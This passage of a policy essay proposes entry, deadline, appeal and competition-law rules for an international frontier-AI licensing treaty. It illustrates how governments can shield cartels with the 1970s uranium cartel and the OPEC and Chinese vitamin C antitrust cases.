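| No vote for incumbents | No licensee, and no official who manages a state's stake in one, may vote on an application, advise on it or see it. |
| No market test | The authority may not consider whether the market needs another developer or whether a licensee would lose income. |

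**Published conditions** stop an authority from inventing a reason to refuse a licence. The WTO paper requires governments to publish all their licensing criteria and the time a decision normally takes. Of the 69 governments that made commitments in the telecommunications negotiations, 63 accepted the paper in whole or in part, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The paper also requires governments to publish their radio frequency allocations, but Sri Lanka stopped doing so when it set up a new website, according to the research organisation LIRNEasia.

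The authority can evade the clause more easily by making a condition vague. If it requires "responsible management" and publishes that requirement, it can still refuse almost anyone. It may have good reason to keep the questions in a bioweapons test secret, so that developers cannot train models to pass it, but it can publish what the test measures and which scores fail.

A clear, public condition can still favour incumbents. The directive forbids states from requiring a business to have operated in their territory for a given period. An AI treaty needs a similar rule to stop authorities from demanding a compliance record that a new firm cannot have.

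**A deadline** stops an authority from keeping a newcomer out by ignoring its application, as the American airline regulator did. Under the directive, the authority must fix the period in advance and may extend it only once. If it doesn't answer in time, the applicant normally gets the licence. But the period starts only when the application is complete, so an official can delay the start by asking for one more document. INTELSAT's six-month limit had the same weakness. The draft therefore allows only one request for information.

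If the deadline for a licensing decision passes, the application could go straight to the appeal body, which would have 30 days to decide. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

The WTO's newer rules on licensing services may be too weak to copy into the treaty. Authorities have to give applicants an indicative timeframe only "to the extent practicable", and a footnote lets them announce in advance that silence means rejection. Drafters may still want to copy the rules because both the United States and China signed the WTO's *Declaration on the Conclusion of Negotiations on Services Domestic Regulation* (2021). The rules took effect for a group of members in February 2024, and 71 governments have committed to them, according to the WTO (2024).

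The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. INTELSAT made newcomers prove that they would do no harm. The draft still lets the authority require an applicant to pass safety tests and admit inspectors, but once the applicant has done so, the authority can reject the application only if it identifies an actual failure.

An authority could get round this by publishing a condition that nobody can meet, such as proof that a model will never help a criminal. If existing licensees have to meet the same conditions, the authority can't refuse a newcomer because nobody knows how to show that such a powerful model is safe without also suspending the incumbents' equally powerful models.

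**Written reasons** let a rejected applicant correct a fault, and they make it easier to see whether the authority treats similar applicants alike. The WTO telecommunications paper requires reasons only if the applicant asks, while the directive requires full reasons for every refusal. An authority would most likely evade this duty by citing national security without details. Lawyers with security clearance could see the secret evidence on the applicant's behalf. The authority should also publish how often it refuses applicants on national security grounds, and which countries they come from.

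**An AI developer should be able to appeal** against a refusal without its government's backing, because its government may favour a rival. INTELSAT's treaty provided binding arbitration only for disputes between states or between a state and INTELSAT, so a company needed a government to take up its case. The appeal body also needs its own technical staff and the power to grant a licence. If it can only order the authority to reconsider, the model may be out of date by the time the authority refuses again.

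**The ban on incumbents' votes** follows the WTO telecommunications paper, which requires a regulator "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier". According to the ITU, the number of countries with a national telecommunications regulator rose from 12 in 1990 to 101 by the end of 2000. The paper was not the only cause of this increase, because many countries were privatising their telephone companies anyway. Its wording also allows a regulator that is separate from the telephone company to answer to the ministry that owns it, so the draft covers the officials who manage the state's stake.

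Incumbents could also influence licensing decisions through an advisory committee. The directive keeps competitors off consultative bodies that deal with individual applications, but it lets authorities consult trade organisations on general questions. The same rule would suit AI, because the authority needs the developers' expertise to write its standards. Licensees should not see the applications either. Satellite companies had to describe their plans to INTELSAT, which gave it time to prepare a response.

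**The ban on a market test** prevents the authority from protecting incumbents in the name of orderly planning. The directive forbids states to make a licence depend on "economic need or market demand", or on the economic effects of the new business. An authority might bring the test back under another name, such as financial stability, so the draft also forbids it to consider a licensee's lost income, which INTELSAT measured. An official could instead claim that another developer would make AI more dangerous, so the states should set any limit on the number of developers, rather than the officials who handle individual applications.

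### What a newcomer has to sell to cover compliance

A developer may be legally allowed to enter the market but unable to afford it. Suppose compliance costs a fixed amount F each year, and the developer keeps a share m of its sales after paying to serve its customers. It needs annual sales of F/m to cover compliance. If F is $200 million and m is 40%, it needs $500 million in sales, before paying anything to train its models. If it has to cut prices to win customers and its margin falls to 20%, it needs $1 billion.

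Suppose that security accounts for $80 million of the $200 million, and that testing, audits and monitoring make up the other $120 million. The rules on who pays, and how often, change the result a great deal:

| Arrangement | Yearly sales needed at a 40% margin |
|---|---|
| The developer pays for everything | $500 million |
| A public body pays the $120 million | $200 million |
| Duties grow with the developer, so the $120 million part costs 10% of sales until it reaches the full amount | $267 million |
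| A second state makes the developer repeat the $120 million part | $800 million |

Graduated duties suit work that depends on the number of customers, such as monitoring how people use a model. Small developers should still have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities in full, and public funding is a better way to make those tests affordable than lighter requirements. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organisation could monitor firms for states that lack the capacity. It could also test models for those states.

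A levy on licensees' sales could pay for this. At 1%, it would raise the newcomer's figure only from $200 million to about $205 million. At Anthropic's revenue rate of August 2026, it would bring in $650 million a year from that company alone, enough to cover $120 million each for five newcomers.

Free testing would not help newcomers much if they had to wait a year for it while incumbents paid private testers and went ahead. The deadline in the treaty should therefore include the time for testing. Even a six-month delay would cost this developer $40 million if it had to maintain its security while it waited.

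The last row of the table shows why states should accept one another's tests. The directive forbids a state from repeating essentially the same checks a business has already undergone in another member state.

### The safety objection to open entry

More licensees give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from. If each licensee independently has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 10% with five licensees and 26% with fifteen. Extra competition among licensees may also make all of them hurry.

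Strict entry conditions partly address this objection. If they cut each licensee's risk to 0.6%, fifteen licensees would have a combined risk of about 9%, slightly less than the risk from five under the laxer rules. But five licensees under the strict rules would have a combined risk of only 3%.

A stronger reply is that a developer without a licence can still train models just below the threshold or move to a state outside the treaty. Open-weight developers were only about four months behind the frontier in 2026, so excluding a capable firm might do little to slow it. Licensing the firm would at least bring it under inspection.

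This reply depends on how well states control AI chips. A ceiling on licences reduces the number of dangerous models if excluded developers cannot get chips. If they can, it mostly moves dangerous development to where inspectors cannot see it. States that want a ceiling should therefore publish their evidence that the controls work, and the ceiling should lapse after a few years unless they renew it.

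### Keeping a capped group open to replacement

If there are only five places, the authority will sometimes have to turn away a developer that meets every condition. Newcomers then need a way to take a place from a current licensee.

The simplest entry rule is to make licences expire. When scarce natural resources or technical capacity limit the number of licences, the EU Services Directive requires states to choose licensees impartially, for a limited period, with no automatic renewal and no advantage for the previous holder. Governments find this hard to accept. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not automatically extend beach businesses' concessions, but in 2018 the Italian parliament extended them by another 15 years. An AI treaty should give each licence a fixed end date that no single state can change.

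Licence expiry could also weaken a cartel. In the earlier example, five licensees with a discount factor of 0.90 and a 5% yearly risk of disruption had an effective factor of 0.855, above the 0.80 they needed. If licences last two years and newcomers win one renewal in five, each member also has, on average, a 10% chance a year of losing its place, and the effective factor falls to about 0.77. That is too low to sustain the cartel if rivals take a year to answer a price cut, though it would still survive if they answered within ten months.

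However, a developer will hesitate to build an expensive data centre if it may lose its licence in two years. It might also rush out a model before the licence ends. Longer licences would reduce both problems but give newcomers fewer chances to enter. A developer that loses its licence will still have dangerous models, so the treaty must require it to keep guarding them or destroy them under supervision.

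Reserved places guarantee that somebody new gets in. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea similarly reserves sites for deep-seabed mining. A company that applies for an ordinary site must offer an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value, and the seabed authority reserves one part for its own mining enterprise or for developing countries. The convention also bars a state from sponsoring an application for another ordinary site to mine metal-rich nodules if its miners already hold 2% of the seabed that is neither reserved nor closed to mining.

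Large companies can still gain access to the reserved areas through small states. The Canadian firm The Metals Company obtained exploration rights in them through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. An AI treaty should therefore limit how many places any one state or ultimate owner can hold. It should give reserved places only to developers that no existing licensee controls or partly owns. If no applicant for a reserved place meets the safety conditions, the place should stay empty.

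The third option is to let a newcomer replace the weakest incumbent at any time. This would put constant pressure on licensees, but the effect would depend on how the authority defined "weakest". If it ranked licensees by the capability of their models, they would have a reason to race. A ranking by safety would be better, but safety scores are uncertain, and a small difference between two developers may be due to chance. A newcomer that has never trained a frontier model would also have little evidence of its safety to offer.

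Expiring licences are the best general rule because every incumbent has to compete for its place at a known date. Expiry dates should be staggered so that at least one place opens each year. Reserving one place for a new entrant would help if incumbents kept winning the renewals. Between expiry dates, a licensee should be replaced only if it falls below the published safety standard, and the best qualified applicant should take its place.

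## When governments organise the cartel: uranium in the 1970s

Good entry rules will not prevent a cartel if the governments that signed the treaty want their developers to form one. In 1972 several governments helped uranium companies fix prices and share out sales. When American buyers later sued, the same governments kept much of the evidence out of American courts.

### How an American ban led to the cartel

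Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than mined uranium. The American government ran the country's enrichment plants, and from the 1960s it refused to enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors. This closed the largest market to foreign mines, some of which had opened with American encouragement.

Gray writes in *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel* that Canada complained in 1970 that its mines were working at a third of capacity while American mines were close to full capacity. In October 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to put off the question until late in the decade. It also planned to sell a 50,000-ton stockpile, with safeguards for the American market but none for foreign ones.

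Companies from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia began meeting in Paris in February 1972, along with the London-based mining group Rio Tinto-Zinc. Time's *Energy* also counts the governments of those four countries as members, but not Britain's. The cartel set minimum prices for sales outside the United States and gave each producing country a share of the market. A secretariat helped members rig their bids so that the chosen company won each order.

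The members did not trust one another. Before the terms were final, the Canadians suspected the Australians of selling as much as they could below the planned prices. One insider told Gray that nobody wanted to attend the meetings, but nobody could risk missing them while the others divided the market.

Gulf Oil's Canadian subsidiary was especially reluctant to join. It already had buyers for its uranium, and its parent company in Pittsburgh could face prosecution under American antitrust law. But Canadian law permitted an export cartel only under certain conditions, and according to Gray, one was that every Canadian producer take part. The energy minister, Donald Macdonald, told Gulf he "urgently hoped" it would join. An internal Gulf memo concluded that refusing would almost certainly damage the company's relations with the government.

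The Canadian cabinet could remove the legal risk by ordering the companies to take part, but it did not want to do so unless they asked. Macdonald's deputy, Jack Austin, explained this to the producers in Johannesburg that May, without mentioning that he already had instructions to draft the regulation. Three companies agreed to ask, and Austin did not require Gulf's consent. In August Macdonald issued the first directive, which set export prices and volumes and divided the sales among the Canadian producers.

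The companies could then say they were obeying the law, although most of them had requested it. AI licensees could do the same by asking a friendly government to order a common price or a limit on output, and the government could cite national security.

### How much the cartel raised the price

The price of uranium rose about sevenfold in four years. These figures come from Gray and from the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *International Uranium Supply and Demand* (1977):

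| Year | Price per pound | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Under $5 outside the United States, $6 inside | The cartel forms |
| 1973 | About $2 higher outside the United States | Oil prices jump, and Australia bans new sales contracts |
| 1975 | $25 | The cartel disbands, and Westinghouse announces that it cannot deliver |
| 1976 | $41 | Utilities look for replacement uranium |

Gray credits the cartel with the $2 increase in 1973 and very little after that. A minimum price has no effect once the market price is above it, and the market price passed the cartel's minimums early in 1974. On this view, the cartel accounts for about 6% of the rise. George White, who ran the uranium broker Nuexco, told the House subcommittee that the cartel's prices had consistently lagged behind American ones.

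The oil shock raised the price of a barrel from about $2.50 in 1972 to $10.50 the next year, which made electricity companies anxious about fuel. Utilities that had bought uranium a few years ahead now wanted longer contracts. American utilities' enquiries about new or longer-term purchases rose from 15,000 tons in 1972 to 150,000 tons in 1973.

American enrichment policy added to the rush. The government began to require long-term enrichment contracts that fixed how much uranium a utility had to deliver and when, so a utility had to find uranium on schedule even if its reactor was running late. The Atomic Energy Commission also proposed to extract less fuel from each ton, which would have required 20% more mined uranium.

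To help sell its reactors, Westinghouse had promised customers uranium at a price that would rise only with the cost of living, but it had not bought most of the uranium. The contracts averaged $9.50 a pound, according to *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems*. Westinghouse would have lost about $2 billion by supplying 65 million pounds at that price when the market price was $40. In September 1975 it told its customers that it could not deliver, and they had to look for uranium elsewhere.

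There was no physical shortage of uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reports that mines were producing more than reactors needed, and that American companies held over two years' supply at the end of 1974. Utilities were paying high prices to build up stocks because they expected a shortage later.

The cartel may have done more damage by withholding uranium than by setting a minimum price. *Unsolvable Conflicts*, a chapter in a legal casebook, reports that American prosecutors accused its members of agreeing to overcharge American middlemen and to refuse to sell to Westinghouse at all. If so, they made it harder for Westinghouse to cover its commitments before prices soared. Australia's ban on new contracts also kept uranium off the market, whether or not it was part of the cartel's plan.

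The US State Department argued that the cartel could not have affected American prices because American utilities were barred from using foreign uranium. But the subcommittee's counsel pointed out that anyone could still buy foreign uranium and store it until the rules changed. Time also reported that many American producers based their prices on world prices. The cartel's minimum prices probably explain little of the increase, but nobody has shown how much its refusals to sell contributed. An authority investigating AI licensees should therefore ask both what they charged and whom they refused to supply.

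The cartel was supposed to run until the mid-1980s but apparently disbanded in early 1975, according to *Uranium Cartel Rules for Orderly Marketing of Uranium* (1977), which reprints the members' own rules. Government support had helped the companies reach an agreement, but they no longer needed that agreement once buyers were offering far more than the agreed price.

### How governments withheld the evidence

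People in the uranium trade knew about the cartel almost from the start. White told the subcommittee that when Nuexco phoned its Canadian and Australian suppliers in 1972, it found they were all in Paris. Soon afterwards, utilities reported that foreign quotations looked surprisingly alike. Nuexco told its subscribers about the meetings that year.

The public learned much more in 1976, after someone took about 200 pages of documents from the Australian company Mary Kathleen Uranium. Friends of the Earth Australia, an environmental group, sent them to an adviser at the California Energy Commission. He and other California officials released summaries to the press, Congress and the Justice Department, and Westinghouse received copies that September.

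Westinghouse needed this evidence because its customers were suing it for about $2 billion, and it wanted to argue that a cartel had made its contracts commercially impracticable. In October it also filed suit in Chicago against 29 uranium producers, seeking about $6 billion. American antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its losses.

Much of the remaining evidence was in Britain, where Rio Tinto-Zinc had its headquarters. *Rio Tinto-Zinc Corporation v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1978), a note in an Australian law review, describes the attempt to obtain this evidence. The English courts at first agreed to help. But the company refused to hand over most of the documents because they might expose it to European fines, and its executives refused to answer questions that might incriminate them under American law.

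The US Justice Department, which was conducting its own criminal investigation, then obtained orders compelling the executives to testify in return for immunity from prosecution. This led the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, to decide that the Americans were using a civil procedure to collect evidence for a criminal investigation. The British government had also told the judges that such American antitrust investigations infringed British sovereignty. Lord Wilberforce observed that in antitrust one state's policy may be "to defend what it is the policy of another state to attack". In December 1977 the House of Lords cancelled the British orders for evidence in *Rio Tinto Zinc Corporation v Westinghouse Electric Corporation*.

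Other governments passed laws to block American requests. Australia's Foreign Proceedings (Prohibition of Certain Evidence) Act of 1976 let its attorney-general stop people from giving evidence to foreign courts. Under Canada's regulations of September 1976, anyone who disclosed information about the cartel or, as Gray describes it, even talked about it could face up to five years in prison. In *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gulf Canada Ltd* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on those regulations to refuse a request for documents, even though Gulf Oil was seeking them from its own Canadian companies.

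Britain went further with the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which weakened foreign penalties as well as foreign investigations. The Act let the government forbid companies to comply with foreign orders and barred British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages. A British company that had already paid triple damages could sue in Britain to recover the two-thirds that exceeded the plaintiff's actual loss.

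Nine of the foreign companies that Westinghouse sued never appeared in court, and in January 1979 the Chicago judge entered judgment against them on liability. The judge also ordered them to give notice before moving more than $10,000 out of the United States. Within hours of learning of the order, Rio Tinto-Zinc told employees of its subsidiaries to move as much money as possible to Canada. One American subsidiary eventually wrote 481 cheques totalling $3.9 million, many of them for slightly less than $10,000, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980).

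Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa submitted arguments against American jurisdiction. The appeal judges were shocked that the governments had "subserviently" presented the companies' case. They let the lawsuit continue, noting that nobody had claimed the governments had ordered the companies' conduct. In 1981, Gulf argued that they had when it asked the US Supreme Court to stop the proceedings in Chicago. The court declined without a written opinion, as *Top U.S. court refuses to halt anti-trust suit* reports.

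Most of the money changed hands in settlements. Westinghouse compensated its customers, including one Virginia utility that received cash, uranium and services worth more than $380 million. According to the Canadian Bar Association, Westinghouse in turn settled with Gulf and two other producers months before the trial was due to start in September 1981. The criminal penalty was far smaller. In June 1978 the court fined Gulf $40,000 on a misdemeanour charge that the company did not contest.

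If a licensing treaty left each country to prosecute cartels under its own law, investigators could meet the same resistance from other governments. Those governments would also have a better excuse, because an AI developer's records might reveal how to build a dangerous model or break into the computers that store it. A government that wanted to protect a cartel could cite those secrets as a reason to withhold ordinary emails about prices.

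### The state companies that could not be prosecuted

In July 1981 Canada charged six uranium companies with conspiring to limit competition in Canada. The Canadian government had organised the international cartel and owned two of the accused companies, Eldorado Nuclear and Uranium Canada. Those two argued that Canada's competition law did not apply to them because they were agents of the Crown, meaning the state.

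In *R. v. Eldorado Nuclear Ltd.; R. v. Uranium Canada Ltd* (1983), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the competition law did not expressly bind the Crown and that agents acting within their authority shared the Crown's immunity. This was unsurprising for Uranium Canada, since senior officials ran it and it could act only with the cabinet's approval.

Eldorado was a harder case because its founding documents left it free to produce and sell uranium without government direction. Two of the seven judges thought it should face the charges, but the majority gave it immunity because a statute made it a Crown agent for all its purposes. Under a similar law, a government could protect an AI developer by naming it a state agent, even if it competed like any private company. Private licensees that joined the same cartel would not share that protection.

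### How a state-backed AI cartel would compare

Uranium and frontier AI both matter to national security, so governments may care more about keeping a domestic supplier in business than about low prices. Both also have few enough leading suppliers for officials to meet with them all at once, and secrecy rules could keep customers from learning what they discussed.

A treaty could also repeat the American mistake of closing a large market and expecting the excluded producers to accept it. If certified states refuse AI from everyone else, the excluded governments may organise their developers to divide up the remaining customers. Prices could rise inside the protected market too. The American uranium ban protected a domestic mining industry that a Justice Department document, quoted by Gray, called "massively anti-competitive".

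A uranium cartel, however, can set one price and count each member's sales, because a pound from Canada can replace a pound from Australia. Both are harder with AI models. A utility with a finished reactor also has no substitute for uranium, while many AI customers could switch to an open-weight model.

Utilities could stockpile uranium, and their fear of a shortage helped drive up the price. Customers cannot store AI answers in the same way, though they can reserve computing power years ahead. A start-up that promises its customers a fixed price for years, without a similar promise from the licensee whose model it uses, would take the same risk as Westinghouse.

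The governments behind the uranium cartel were mostly on friendly terms and shared a grievance against the United States. The American and Chinese governments are rivals, so they are more likely to protect two separate AI cartels than to sponsor one together. Uranium producers also organised when they could produce far more than customers wanted, whereas AI developers in 2026 were short of computing power. Governments would have more reason to sponsor an AI cartel if demand fell after their developers had built too many data centres.

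## Making state-backed licensees answerable to competition law

Canada's Supreme Court let two state-owned uranium companies escape prosecution because they were agents of the Crown. Customers of a state-backed AI licensee might do better in another country's courts, which would ask five questions about any collusive agreement:

1. Did it affect a market whose competition law reaches conduct abroad?
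2. Is the defendant a state and, if so, was it acting as a business?
3. Would the court have to rule on whether a foreign government's act was valid?
4. Did a foreign government require the agreement, or only approve of it?
5. Has the court's own government exempted it?

State ownership protects a licensee less than one might expect. An order from a government can protect even a private company.

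### Which customers can sue

In 1931 a Canadian aluminium company and the main European producers set up a Swiss company to limit their output. In the 1945 Alcoa case, a US federal appeals court held that American competition law covers an agreement made abroad if the parties meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did.

In 1982 Congress limited the Sherman Act's reach over foreign trade to conduct that significantly harms American imports, domestic commerce or exporters. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that limit in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel. It held that companies that had bought vitamins abroad could not sue in the United States if their losses were independent of the harm to Americans. The buyers replied that the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in America,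 but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that this link was too indirect.

If AI licensees fixed a single world price, an American bank could sue in the United States, while a Kenyan hospital that paid the same price would normally have to rely on Kenyan law. A treaty that leaves enforcement to national courts will best protect customers in large markets.

The European Union's Court of Justice held in its 1988 Wood Pulp judgment that producers in Finland, Canada, the United States and elsewhere could not escape European competition law by agreeing their prices outside the European Community, because they had carried out the agreement by selling inside it. In 2017 the Court also accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. China's competition law covers foreign conduct that restricts competition in China. A licensee that sells worldwide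 will therefore usually come under at least one strong competition law, and its best defences will concern the role of governments.

### When a state counts as a business

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. A company shares this protection if a foreign government directly owns most of its shares. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a subsidiary of a state-owned company does not qualify through ownership alone, so an AI developer that a government owned through another company would often have no immunity. In 2023 the Court ruled that the Act does not shield a state-owned company from criminal prosecution, though older common-law rules might.

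The hardest part is deciding which activities count as commercial. In 1978 an American union, the International Association of Machinists, sued the oil cartel OPEC and its 13 member states for fixing prices. None of the defendants appeared in court, so the judge appointed experts and heard from other interested groups. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, represented one of these groups and argued for a narrow definition of commercial activity.

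In 1979 the judge ruled that OPEC's members were immune. Private companies can fix prices, but only a government can set the terms on which anyone may remove oil from its territory, and the judge took OPEC's members to be doing the latter. The judge also held that states are not "persons" under the Sherman Act, and that the union had not shown that OPEC caused the American price increases.

On appeal, the court upheld the result for a different reason, the act of state doctrine, under which American courts refuse to judge the legality of some official acts that foreign governments perform in their own territory. In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum*, Choy (1981) wrote that an order against OPEC's members could insult them and interfere with American diplomacy. The court was also reluctant to condemn OPEC because it found no international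 consensus against cartels.

Scalia later wrote two Supreme Court opinions that undercut both rulings, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains. In 1990 the Court limited the act of state doctrine to cases in which a judge must decide whether a foreign official act is valid, so embarrassing a foreign government was no longer enough to trigger it. In 1992 the Court held that a state acts commercially when it behaves like a private player in a market rather than its regulator. Buying boots is therefore commercial, even if they are for the army. The blog argues that the same reasoning makes limiting oil production commercial, because private companies can do it too. That seems right, although every lawsuit against OPEC has failed so far.

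A state-owned licensee that agreed on a token price with its rivals would be acting as a business under the 1992 test. But a ministry that capped the computing power of every licensee would look like a regulator, even if the cap raised prices as much as a cartel's quotas would. A government that wanted to protect a cartel would therefore have a reason to move the decision from the company to the ministry.

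### The Chinese vitamin C case

A foreign government's approval does not excuse a cartel in American courts. In 1993 London reinsurers argued that British law permitted their agreement, but the Supreme Court held that they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreement. Companies also cannot escape liability by soliciting a foreign government's approval. In 1927 the Court refused to protect American banks that had persuaded Mexican officials to give them a monopoly over sisal, a plant fibre.

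A company may have a defence, called foreign sovereign compulsion, if a foreign government actually ordered its conduct. An American court excused oil companies on this ground in 1970 because Venezuela's oil ministry could have stopped them from exporting if they had disobeyed its rules. The defence covers only what the government forced the company to do, and courts have usually wanted evidence that disobedience would bring serious penalties.

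A case against China's vitamin C manufacturers tested how far a government order could protect them from competition law. The Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021) describes how a price war that began in 1996 led the industry to consolidate around four large manufacturers. In 1997 the government required exporters to have licences, set production quotas and told the companies to coordinate export prices through a committee. An exporter that charged too little could lose part of its quota or its right to export. By 2001 Chinese suppliers had 60% of the world market.

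China joined the World Trade Organization that December and replaced this system with a looser one. A chamber of commerce under the government's authority now stamped an export contract only if the price met an agreed minimum, and customs officers checked for the stamp. China told the WTO that it had given up export administration of vitamin C.

The minimum was $3.35 a kilogram, but the manufacturers often tried to charge much more. In June 2003 they agreed on $9.20, and a few weeks later they were all quoting less.

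American buyers sued in 2005. The manufacturers generally accepted that they had fixed prices but said Chinese law had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The trial court concluded that the manufacturers had colluded voluntarily. Three of them settled for a total of $33.5 million. In March 2013 a jury found the fourth, Hebei Welcome, and its parent company liable for $54.1 million. After trebling the damages and accounting for the settlements and legal fees, the judge ordered the two companies to pay $147.8 million.

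In 2016 the appeal court threw out the award. It held that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law in such a case. The American Antitrust Institute urged the Supreme Court not to give foreign governments what would amount to a veto over American competition law, according to *AAI Warns Supreme Court Against Shielding Foreign Export Cartels from Antitrust Scrutiny*.

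The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeal court in 2018. Judges must give a foreign government's statement respectful consideration, but it does not bind them (SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*). They should consider, among other things, whether the government has said something different before. Clarke (2018), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*, reports that the Ministry's lawyer could not name a single country that followed the rule China wanted. Clarke also quotes the manufacturers' own expert, who said that a binding order in China could come by telephone. If an AI licensee claimed to have received such a call, a court would have very little evidence to check.

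The appeal court then examined the Chinese rules itself and dismissed the case again in August 2021. It relied on international comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. To decide whether the two countries' laws conflicted, it looked only at the laws as written, so the manufacturers did not have to show that China would have punished them. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion-Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) says this makes the defence easier to use. The court also considered that Chinese companies had acted in China, and that enforcing the award would probably annoy the Chinese government. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022. Hebei Welcome and its parent owed nothing, while the companies that had settled had paid $33.5 million.

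Judge Richard Wesley dissented, arguing that Chinese law required at most a minimum price of $3.35 and that the manufacturers had chosen to collude on anything above that. One company's executive had testified that it was free to set its own prices above the minimum. The majority answered that the rules also required the companies to coordinate market prices. Wesley's reading fits better with how the system worked, since the stamp enforced only the minimum, and when the manufacturers could not agree on a price in November 2002, each quoted its own. *Divined Comity*, a law review note, also concludes that the majority was wrong.

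A government could give its AI licensees the same defence by publishing a rule directing them to "coordinate" prices, even if it rarely enforced the rule. But the decision binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the majority stressed that private buyers had brought the case without the support of the Justice or State Department. A judge would find it harder to dismiss a prosecution by the American government, which would already have accepted the diplomatic consequences.

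European law pays more attention to whether a company had any choice. In 1997, in a case about French horse-race betting, the Court of Justice held that a company escapes liability only if the law requires its conduct or leaves it no room to compete. The Wood Pulp judgment had already used similar reasoning when it held that American producers could not rely on a US statute permitting export cartels, because the statute did not require them to form one.

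In 2003 the Court considered an Italian law that had made match manufacturers join a consortium. It ruled that Italy's competition authority must disregard any such law that breaks EU rules. Manufacturers that had no choice could not be penalized for their past conduct, but they could be if they continued after the authority's decision became final. This solution works within the EU because EU law overrides Italian law. The Court cannot set aside a Chinese law in the same way, so it is less clear what it would do about a binding Chinese order.

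### Exemptions from the court's own government

American law has a separate exemption, called state action, for US state governments. In Parker v. Brown (1943), the Supreme Court let California run a programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price. The Court found no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to stop a state from governing its own economy. But it added that a state cannot protect private companies merely by authorising them to break the Act.

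The Midcal case of 1980 set two conditions for the exemption. The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the private companies do. California required wine producers to file prices and wholesalers to charge them, but no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable. The state charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of wine below the filed price. California had stated its policy clearly enough, but it did not actively supervise the pricing, so the exemption did not apply.

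In 2015 the Court held that the supervision condition applies to a licensing board controlled by people who work in the market, just as it applies to private companies. The case concerned North Carolina's dental board, which had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. If California set up an AI licensing board controlled by developers' employees, it would need the same active supervision by the state.

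China and France cannot claim this exemption, because it exists to protect the independence of American states within a federal system. Extending the two conditions to every government in an AI treaty would help against vague instructions to "coordinate", but a government could still run a cartel openly as long as it supervised the prices.

Federal regulation can also displace competition law without an explicit exemption, which lawyers call implied immunity. In 2007 the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit against investment banks over the way they sold new shares. The securities regulator had authority over that conduct and was using it, and antitrust courts might have punished banks for things the regulator wanted to allow. Congress can prevent this by stating in a statute that competition law still applies. It did so in the telecommunications law of 1996, and in 2004 the Court held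 that this wording ruled out implied immunity. Any American law that puts an AI treaty into effect should contain the same provision.

### Three licensees that fix a price

Suppose that three licensees agree never to charge less than $10 per million tokens, and American and European customers pay more as a result.

A private American company would have the weakest defence. It is not a state, and an official's encouragement would not help it much. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that excuse from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The American arrangements of 2026 rest on an executive order and an unpublished framework, so they probably give developers no immunity either. If a new statute let a regulator supervise licensees' prices, courts would be more likely to find implied immunity unless Congress expressly ruled it out. In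 Europe, the company could not rely on American approval.

A Chinese state-owned company could claim sovereign immunity if the government directly owned most of its shares, but selling AI is commercial, so the claim should fail. The act of state doctrine should not help it either, since a court could rule against the cartel agreement without declaring any act of the Chinese government invalid. Its best defence would be that a Chinese rule required the licensees to agree on prices, but a private Chinese company could use that defence just as easily.

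The third licensee is a joint venture that several governments create by treaty. It would form a cartel if it agreed the price of its product with the other two licensees, but not if it set that price alone. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have the same immunity in American courts as foreign governments, with the same exception for commercial activity. But a treaty can give an organisation more protection.

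The companies that own the venture might be partly immune too. The satellite company PanAmSat sued COMSAT, which held the American share in INTELSAT. In 1991 an appeal court ruled that COMSAT was immune when it acted as INTELSAT's American member, but not when it did business as an ordinary carrier. European law makes a similar distinction. In 1994 the Court of Justice decided that competition law did not cover Eurocontrol, an international air traffic organisation, because controlling airspace is a public function. Selling AI is not a public function, so the joint venture should keep any safety inspectors in a separate body from its sales staff.

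### What a treaty could change

Four remedies would close different gaps, and the vitamin C case is a useful test of each:

| Remedy | Would it have changed the vitamin C result? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States waive immunity for their licensees | No, since the manufacturers did not rely on sovereign immunity | It leaves the defence of government orders in place |
| States may not require or approve price agreements, and such an order is no defence | Probably | A licensee may have to choose between disobeying its government and paying damages abroad |
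| A competition clause has its own tribunal | It could have told China to repeal the rule, but might not have compensated buyers | States dislike being sued |
| Only licensees that comply may sell in member states | Perhaps, but buyers depended on Chinese supplies | Suspending a licensee leaves fewer competitors |

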